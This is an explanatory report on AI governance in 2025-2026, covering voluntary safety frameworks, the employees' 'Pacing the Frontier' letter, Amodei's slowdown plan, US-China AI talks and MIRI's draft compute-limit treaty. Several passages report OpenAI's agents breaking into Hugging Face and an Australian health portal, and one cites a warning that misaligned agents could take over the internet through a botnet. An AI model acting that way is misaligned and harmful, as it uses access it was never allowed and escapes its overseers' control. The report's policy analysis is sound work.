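California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework with measurable risk levels, including at least one higher than the model has already reached. Companies had already written such frameworks voluntarily, so lawmakers did not have to invent them. The White House is considering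 giving the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

But turning a voluntary framework into law can preserve its weaknesses. California still lets each developer define its own thresholds, and a company that risks a fine for breaking its own rules has a reason to write vaguer ones. The fine is also small compared with the gain from skipping a safeguard. In the example above, a company certain of being caught would have to expect more than 25 maximum fines for the safeguard to be the cheaper choice.

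On a sceptical view, companies keep these promises only when doing so requires little sacrifice. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic already had frameworks before Seoul and that the organisers drew on them. These three companies therefore mostly agreed to continue what they were doing. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge also fits this view. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argues more generally that companies have commercial reasons to resist expensive rules. It adds that the United States has little incentive to restrain its own industry through an international agreement, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models.

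Cost does not fully explain the gaps in companies' frameworks. The median framework fell furthest short of the best existing practice in governance, where companies could borrow well-established arrangements from banking or aviation. Most had no executive risk officer and no internal audit of AI risk. Adding these would cost far less than cancelling a model, but it would also give someone inside the company the standing to object to a release. OpenAI, by contrast, accepted a large cost in September 2026 when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. That decision was consistent with the Seoul clause on models that a company cannot make safe enough, though the commitments may have played no part in it.

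The evidence for voluntary standards is therefore strongest on disclosure, which two jurisdictions have made a legal duty and which is a relatively small burden on companies. It is much weaker on holding back a finished model, where developers still choose the threshold and judge whether they have crossed it. Chatham House expects that binding international rules may come only after a crisis has made inaction more damaging than cooperation. The break-ins of 2026 brought six chief competitors to the White House within three months, but the agreement they signed was voluntary and included only American companies.

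## The 2026 calls for a mutual slowdown and the governments' answers

The White House Accord does not limit how fast its signatories develop AI. Two months before it was signed, employees of several signatory companies had gone further, asking the US government for the means to slow down AI development everywhere at once. In September Dario Amodei turned the idea into a plan that included China. By late November the American and Chinese governments had agreed to discuss AI's dangers and to set up a channel for reporting accidents, but neither had agreed to slow down.

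### The employees' letter

Employees of leading AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which AI could advance faster than anyone could understand or control it. They said society might then need more time, but each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of AI development. thezvi reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatures.

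Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. Support among ordinary staff was thinner and uneven. thezvi relays a count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google DeepMind, roughly 10%, 3% and 2% of their employees. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was notably absent. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the day of publication, when it had 1,134 entries, almost a quarter of them anonymous.

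The signatories did not call for an immediate slowdown, partly because they disagree about whether one will be necessary. Dean Ball of OpenAI does not know whether or when a slowdown will be needed, but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may urgently want an international slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, in the near future. Another OpenAI employee who signed opposes a stop.

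People with such different views can agree on preparation because it can be worthwhile even if nobody uses it. Suppose the tools cost 1 unit to develop, and a well-run slowdown would prevent 100 units of damage if needed. Someone who sees only a 5% chance of needing it would still expect the tools to prevent 5 units of damage, five times their cost. The argument depends on the tools taking a long time to build, since otherwise governments could wait for clearer evidence. Thezvi believes they do, because a slowdown needs diplomacy, technical work and competent officials, none of which a government can produce in a crisis.

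Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted a treaty to limit computing power, considers the letter's wording too mild. He complains that its phrase "emerging risks" could mean either AI systems that break into other companies' computers or AI systems that replace humanity. The difference affects what an agreement would have to do. A few months and some outside audits might be enough to fix July's security failures, but a slowdown meant to prevent human extinction would have to last until researchers knew how to align a superintelligence, and nobody knows how long that would take.

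The signatories also risked little by signing the letter, since none of them promised to do anything. The letter is mainly useful as evidence of what rivals want. In a trust dilemma, a developer that would hold back if others did needs some reason to think its rivals are also willing to do so, and senior staff at four competing companies had now said in public that they were. However, employees do not decide when their companies release a model, and a board may overrule a chief scientist who favours restraint.

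The US government had already shown that it could hold American companies back. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised concerns about its capabilities. But the US government had no way to hold back foreign developers, or to prove to a foreign government that an American slowdown was real.

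### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Two developments had persuaded him. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, as AI systems did more of the work of building their successors, and OpenAI's agents had shown at Hugging Face what misaligned systems could already do. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports his warning that a slightly more capable group of agents, with the same misalignment, could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

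His plan has three steps:

- Every leading developer would admit outside evaluators and give them much the same access as its employees.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic countries would seek an agreement with China, which could take any of four forms. The least demanding is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and the most demanding is a full pause.

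Anthropic took the first step unilaterally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it, and Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Altman supported slower progress in principle and committed to the evaluators, while Musk named no policy.

Admitting evaluators is the easiest of the three steps to take alone because it does not slow a developer down. For Anthropic, the main drawbacks are the expense and the risk of leaks. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that the company hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A rival gains no customers from this, though it could gain many if Anthropic accepted a six-month delay.

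Embedded evaluators could still make a later slowdown easier to enforce. With an employee's access, they might see a developer's training runs and how much of its research it has automated. This would help them judge how fast it is working on its next model, which they cannot tell from testing a finished one. That would raise q, the chance of detecting a cheater. It would reassure competitors only if the evaluators could report what they saw to a government or to one another, and the developer could not dismiss them for doing so.

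Critics doubt that the evaluators would be independent. The American Conservative notes that METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes the broader complaint that Amodei was winning the race he wanted to slow. Karpf, a writer on technology and politics, agrees with him that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but rejects the idea that the industry should police itself. Both objections would be much weaker if a government chose the evaluators and set the limits. Amodei partly agrees, since he calls regulation of all leading American developers the most effective way to slow progress. In November he published a second essay with proposed principles for legislation.

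### Why companies cannot make the deal themselves

Nolan's sources say that a company cannot credibly slow down on its own, because it would lose ground to less careful rivals and nobody could confirm that it had slowed. They want a neutral, government-backed arrangement that holds every company to the same rules at the same time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation similarly.

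American antitrust law is also an obstacle to an agreement among the companies. A company may delay its own model, but competitors generally may not agree to limit what they supply. A safety motive may not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, names antitrust among the difficulties of a slowdown.

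Amodei therefore asks for a waiver that would let developers agree on limits. An American waiver would not protect them from European competition law, so companies that sell in Europe might need a second one. A law that imposed the same limits on every developer would avoid the problem, because the companies would not have to make an agreement with each other. It would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate.

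Such deals are legally suspect because they can enrich the companies that make them. If all the leading developers slow down, each can earn money from its current model for longer before a better one replaces it. The American Conservative expects Amodei's proposals to create a cartel and strangle new companies with expensive rules. President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit.

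Cartel profits would make a slowdown more stable, because each member would lose less by holding back. But they would also give the companies a reason to want a slowdown even if it did nothing for safety. The design of the limits could partly separate the profit motive from the safety motive. If limits applied only to the most capable models, smaller developers could catch up while the leaders waited, so the leaders would gain less from a delay that did nothing for safety. The leaders would also lose more money from the slowdown and might be less willing to accept it.

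### Asking China to slow down while pulling ahead

Amodei wants the United States to increase its lead over China while seeking an agreement. He supports tighter chip export controls, better security and action against distillation. The New Indian Express sees a contradiction in this position. It applies the model by Roussel and colleagues and concludes that Amodei assumes a subversion game, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. It argues that the laggard in such a game will stop racing if it comes to fear a catastrophe more, and that cutting off its chips does not increase that fear.

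The model's formulas can be used to check this. The figures below again assume that the winner takes everything and that racing carries a 15% risk of losing control. The second column gives the minimum harm from losing control, relative to the value of winning, at which a laggard would keep to a joint pause.

| Frontrunner's lead | Cost at which the laggard keeps to a pause | Laggard's chance of winning if only it races | Risk of disaster if only it races |
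|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.6 | 82% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 38% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 4.1 | 8% | 1% |

A wider lead makes the laggard harder to persuade, since it has almost no chance of winning unless it races. But the wider lead also makes a refusal less dangerous, because the laggard will probably lose anyway. In this model, chip controls help a country that plans to slow down alone but hinder one that wants its rival's consent. Amodei's policy makes sense as insurance in case China refuses. It would fit better with his hope for an agreement if the United States offered to relax some controls in exchange for limits it could verify, which would give China a reason to accept.

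Beijing's first response suggests that consent will be hard to get. According to Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook". Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, which accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper has its own reasons to reject an American proposal, but the charge has some basis, since Amodei openly wants to keep advanced chips out of China.

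Verification is a further obstacle. Amodei proposes a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement and compares it to SALT, the arms talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. It prefers the comparison with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance.

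Embedded evaluators could provide the missing measurement in American companies. They would be much harder to place in Chinese companies, because an evaluator with an employee's access would see military and commercial secrets. Such secrets are why Vaynman and Volpe doubt that AI inspections are possible. Inspectors could check a limit on computing power more easily, but such a limit would control the speed of progress only indirectly. Amodei concedes that developers might get around limits on what goes into AI research.

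### A dialogue and a channel for incidents

Neither government took up Amodei's proposal for a slowdown. The New Indian Express reports that Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" within three days of the essay, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. But officials from the two countries were already discussing the dangers. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported such talks on 21 September, a few days before Xi visited Washington.

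Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced the results late on 25 September. The two countries would hold a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and open a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The White House said they had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

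In its statement of 26 September, China called the same arrangement the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). Reuters reported that Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the new term. Both governments confirmed the incident channel and agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

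The difference in names could cause trouble. In most writing on AI safety, superintelligence means a future system, and people who want to ban it do not want to ban today's chatbots. American officials now use the word for all AI. If the two countries ever negotiated a limit on superintelligence, they would first have to agree on which systems the word covers.

They also had not settled what counts as an incident or how much each would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's broadcaster for foreign audiences, that a likely case would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI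 research from deliberate attacks, and thinks news of an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

The threshold determines how much governments could learn about misalignment through the channel. OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government health portal as well as Hugging Face. Triolo's threshold would cover a similar break-in in China or the United States, so each government might learn early how often AI systems do things their developers did not intend. Under Chan's threshold, officials might hear only about the few cases that ended badly.

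Triolo points out that neither government can report an incident it has not heard about, so each would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need an agreed reporting threshold and technical staff to run the exchange. Even then, a government might withhold a report because it could reveal how capable a secret system was or which weakness the system had exploited. Triolo expects the channel to last only if both sides protect such information.

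### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could still buy under licence, and Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they tried to develop their own. Analysts told CNA, in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), that the restrictions would test the improvement in relations.

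Before meeting Xi, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management, as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had said the day before that the lack of global governance posed an enormous risk.

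Xi sounded more willing than Trump to accept rules. He told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Earlier in the year he had called for more laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' positions on regulation. The measures Xi listed would help a government manage AI as it advances, but none would slow it down. Despite the difference in their speeches, neither government proposed a mutual slowdown.

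On American television the next day, Bessent described one new agreement. He said that Trump and Xi wanted humans "always" to be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the same interview he put it more narrowly, saying that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without a human. The narrower version would allow an AI system to choose targets by itself in a small operation, or to run most of a large one once a human had approved its launch. VOA reports that the agreement does not appear in any of the statements released after the talks, so there is no written text to show which version the leaders meant.

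The agreement could still matter if both governments honoured it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's armed forces hope to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. He warned that without clear limits, wartime commanders might come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A human who could refuse an order would be some protection against a misaligned military system. But the agreement applies only to how armed forces use AI. It would not stop a developer from training or releasing a misaligned system, and an officer with seconds to decide might approve the system's advice anyway.

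On 20 November Trump added that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He said the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. The announcement is compatible with his speech the day before if he objects to global institutions but not to a deal between two powers. Such a deal could be enough to begin with, because the United States and China have most of the leading developers.

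It is unclear whether the Super Intelligence Dialogue held its November meeting. Officials had expected to hold it around the summit, and the leaders did discuss AI, but AsiaOne, KJZZ and VOA do not mention a separate session. The trade talks moved faster. A working group on farm trade first met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). AsiaOne reported that Trump and Xi would next meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs still unresolved.

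### What these steps do to the incentives

An incident channel neither penalizes racing nor reduces what a country gives up by slowing down. If the two governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, the channel cannot produce a slowdown, because each would still do better by racing.

In a trust dilemma, the channel could help by making each state more confident that the other will hold back, but it could also make a mutual race less frightening. Suppose joint restraint is worth 3, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0. Each state then holds back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. If the channel prevents some accidents from turning into wars, and this raises the value of a mutual race to 1.5, the threshold rises to 60%. A state whose confidence has risen from 45% to 65% after months of honest reports will switch from racing to restraint, but one whose confidence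 has risen only to 55% will keep racing.

The channel could still be useful, since preventing an accidental war is worthwhile even during a race. But the reports would probably do little directly to build confidence that the other country had slowed down, because they would only show that an AI system had misbehaved.

They may be most likely to promote restraint by changing how dangerous each government thinks AI is. A series of detailed warnings from the other side could raise a government's estimate of the harm from losing control, making it more likely to keep to a joint pause. The New Indian Express complains that Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and only one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing, although the data might do more to persuade China. But the effect might be greater in Washington, because Chinese officials can already read what American companies have published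 about their own incidents, while American officials may know much less about accidents in China.

The chip restrictions affect the race more directly, because they reduce China's chance of winning it. Bessent defends them as a way to keep the American lead, which he calls the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The lead could also let the United States slow down without falling behind, but he did not say the country would use it for this. If the United States keeps racing, the restrictions give China little reason to expect American restraint, which makes a trust dilemma harder to solve.

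Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each side still hopes to win. Events in Shenzhen fit his view, since two months of diplomacy added only an unwritten agreement and a promise of unspecified guardrails.

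McGuire also thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence. Sisson expects no breakthrough but says even a modest agreement could become the foundation for a larger one. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be satisfied at first if each side explained how it sees the dangers and what it could do about them at home. These analysts value the channel because officials who have exchanged accurate reports on small matters will find it easier to negotiate about large ones.

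The Cold War offers some support for both views. Commentators have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to set up in June 1963. They signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than two months later. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the year before, and the hotline may have resulted from their new caution more than it helped bring about the treaty. They did not cap their long-range missiles until 1972, by which time the Soviet Union had built many more. If AI advances as quickly as the signatories of the July letter fear, the United States and China may not have the nine years that Washington and Moscow took to agree on a missile limit after setting up the hotline.

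## MIRI's draft treaty: inspected limits on computing power

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft treaty, with a commentary on each article, that the United States and China could start from if they ever decide to limit AI together. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

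The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell before training whether a system will be that capable, so the treaty limits training compute, which inspectors can measure. The limit applies whether or not anyone thinks a system is dangerous, so it would also stop large training runs that developers wrongly believed to be safe.

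The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries, and each would have a veto. A technical body would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could change a limit for up to 30 days without waiting for the council.

### What the treaty would ban

The treaty measures training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. It measures the power of a group of chips by comparison with the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

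| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training below these limits | Above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site |
| Training | Up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Keeping chips together or networked | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in a registered, monitored facility |

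These limits are low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. People could keep using those models. Sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so the owner of a small unregistered cluster could not easily train a banned model. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing.

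A low limit reduces the gain from a small violation. A state that secretly used three times the permitted computing power would only have a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can already download. To get far ahead, it would need a much larger training run, and other states would have longer to notice and respond. But the parties also give up more under a low limit, because they go without every useful system that would need a larger run.

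### Limits on research

Developers could make AI more capable by improving their algorithms even if compute were capped, so the treaty also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips, and on ways to spread a training run across many small clusters that inspectors might miss. The technical body would classify this research as either controlled, meaning it could continue under monitoring, or banned. No party could fund, teach, publish or host banned research. Work on applications such as drug discovery could continue, but any training run above 10²² FLOP could use only methods from an approved list.

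The parties would check the research limits by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They suggest paying some of these staff to do other work, and cite a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

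A ban on research is much harder to verify than a limit on compute. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on an entirely new approach to AI without attracting attention. The ban would still make secret projects less productive, because they could no longer rely on steady published improvements.

### From the factory to the data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies four ways to break a rule on large-scale AI, all of which verification has to address. A state could lie about what a data centre is computing, or describe the work honestly and hope nobody notices it breaks the rules. It could also run a second, secret job in a registered data centre, or use a cluster that inspectors do not know about.

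Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to its installation in a registered data centre. Production depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them, and two or three companies dominate the market for the memory the processors need. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and even a broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors had certified its destruction.

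Inspecting Taiwan's chip factories would be complicated because few governments recognise Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which lets the agency inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities although Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. China's chip industry is small but growing, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

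Watching factories would not reveal where existing chips are. The table combines Scher and colleagues' estimates of how quickly a cluster could reach the 10²⁴ limit, how easily authorities could find it, and how soon after the treaty takes effect they should have registered it.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach the limit | Ease of finding it | Target for registration |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
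| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Difficult | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Very difficult | Year 2 |

The last target conflicts with the treaty's own text, which gives states 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100s.

The largest clusters are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can detect their power lines, cooling equipment and heat. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that none is a disguised data centre. Authorities would look for smaller clusters using sales records, offers to buy chips, and undercover operations against smugglers.

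A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could reach the limit within two weeks, but would need more than three years to reach 100 times the limit. A cluster of 10,000 chips could do that in only four months. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China, so a secret project might not need to divert any chips that inspectors had counted.

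Inspectors would then have to check what the registered clusters were computing. The treaty lets people run existing models but bans large training runs. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so owners could install cables that are fast enough to run models but too slow to train them. Inspectors could also measure power use, install tamper-proof cameras and repeat part of a declared job to see whether the result matched. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

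Finally, intelligence agencies would keep looking for secret projects, and the treaty would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful to international inspectors for finding clusters of any registrable size, whereas satellites work well only for clusters of about 10,000 chips or more. Someone helping to build a secret superintelligence might also fear it and so have a personal reason to report it.

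### What works today

Baker and colleagues describe six verification methods, three technical and three that rely on people. Each could in principle cover all four kinds of violation, so if one method missed a violation, another could still catch it.

| Method | How it would work | State of development in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip keeps a record of what it runs | Basic versions exist, but attackers could probably defeat them |
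| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared job | Needs research and new equipment |
| Sensors | Power readings show whether the declared jobs account for all the computing | Needs research and secure computers to analyse the readings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Nearly ready, but of uncertain effectiveness |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Nearly ready, but of uncertain effectiveness |
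| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and cyber operations | In use, but of uncertain effectiveness |

Some of the technology has passed small trials. Confidential Computing is a chip feature that lets an inspector run an agreed test on a model without the inspector seeing the model or its owner seeing the test. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it for a trial safety evaluation with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. But Anthropic wanted that trial to work, while a treaty inspector might face a government determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical methods until researchers substantially improve them.

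Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip security able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop. They think engineers could then adapt existing chips in a year or two if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Until then, the treaty would need inspectors on site all the time.

Baker and colleagues are optimistic about the longer term. They found a plausible solution to every practical problem they identified, though many of the solutions are still only proposals and their working paper had not yet been peer reviewed. Their task was also easier than enforcing the treaty. They consider only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, because smaller ones would require more precise and intrusive checks. Two thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 15 times as many operations as the treaty allows. Methods designed to catch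 the largest projects could therefore miss a smaller run that the treaty bans.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements and how states could verify them. It makes pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics so that its conclusions are more robust, according to IAPS's summary. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published it, describes the ideal as a system that shows one state that another is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make this possible. If he is right, governments could avoid the choice Coe and Vaynman describe between inspections too weak to catch cheating and inspections too revealing to accept.

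### Detection and punishment

In the opening section's first prisoner's dilemma, joint restraint was worth 3 to each state and racing alone 5. If a detected cheater loses 5, racing alone has a lower expected value than joint restraint once the chance of detection exceeds 40%.

Suppose each of the six methods has a 30% chance of exposing a given violation. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. The three methods that rely on people would together have a 66% chance, which would also be enough to deter cheating. But these three may not be independent in a country that watches its citizens closely, because an engineer who is afraid to contact a foreign inspector will also be afraid to tell the truth in an interview. If all three tend to fail together, their combined chance could fall to about 30%, which would be too low to deter cheating.

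A state that wants to cheat will also choose the kind of violation inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 90% of secret jobs in registered data centres but only 30% of hidden clusters, the state would build a hidden cluster, and extra inspectors at the registered sites would do little to deter it.

A party that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. The accused state would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year. But both members of the Executive Council, the United States and China, would have to agree to an inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. The Soviet Union had a similar power under the Biological Weapons Convention. A refusal would be suspicious, and other states would still have their own intelligence agencies, but those agencies might not be able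 to see inside a building.

Punishment would increase in steps. A party accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, require the party to give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could attack the project by hacking it or bombing its data centre. The attacker would not need the council's permission, but the council would review the attack afterwards. The other parties would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate attack.

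Losing a data centre and perhaps starting a war would be a very large penalty, but the threat is weaker if a cheater doubts that its rival would attack. If the cheater would lose 50 in an attack and sees a one in ten chance of one, its expected loss is only 5. Scher and colleagues cite attacks on nuclear facilities in Iran and weapons sites in Iraq as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. A strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be far more dangerous for the attacker, so the target might doubt that it would happen.

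Because the treaty leaves chips in use, a state that openly broke it could immediately start a large training run in its own data centres. Scher and colleagues concede that other states may have too little time to stop it. If the parties destroyed their chips and chip factories, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI. Keeping the chips also helps deter cheating, because a state that discovered a violation could quickly resume its own programme.

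Scher and colleagues mention an optional kill switch that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's registered chips. The switch would make open cheating harder, but it could reward secret cheating, since a state with a hidden cluster could disable its rival's chips and continue alone.

A state could leave the treaty after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable. It could still face attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. These terms reduce what a state gains by leaving by the rules, but they may also encourage a government that wants to leave to cheat or refuse to hand over its chips.

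### States that stay outside

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A treaty meant to last for decades therefore has to restrain other countries too.

MIRI argues that the treaty would not need every country to join. Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-members, whose existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. They could also ban imports of AI services from non-members, so that companies there could not profit from ignoring the rules. Countries that joined could use the coalition's supervised computing power, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring.

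Like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, these restrictions would work best on countries that depend on imports. MIRI worries more about researchers, because even a few experts who moved abroad could greatly strengthen a project outside the treaty. The treaty would make it illegal for them to do banned research anywhere, and the parties would fund jobs in safer fields, which would make the researchers more expensive for an outsider to hire.

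### A fixed limit and better algorithms

The treaty's most serious technical weakness is that better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues take their main estimate of this effect from Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the compute needed to reach a given capability level had fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 within the limit after one year. After three years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what would have taken 27 times as much compute when the treaty began.

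Progress could also be much faster than average. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. If a similar advance came on top of a normal year's improvement, the total gain would be about 22-fold. The table compares the historical rate with a hypothetical gain of 16-fold a year. "Effective compute" is how much the same limit achieves relative to the treaty's first day. The other columns show how long 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep unregistered, would take to train a model equivalent to one trained at the original limit.

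| Years since the treaty began | Effective compute at 3× a year | Time for 16 H100s | Effective compute at 16× a year | Time for 16 H100s |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 2 years | 1 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 | 8 months | 16 | 46 days |
| 2 | 9 | 81 days | 256 | 3 days |
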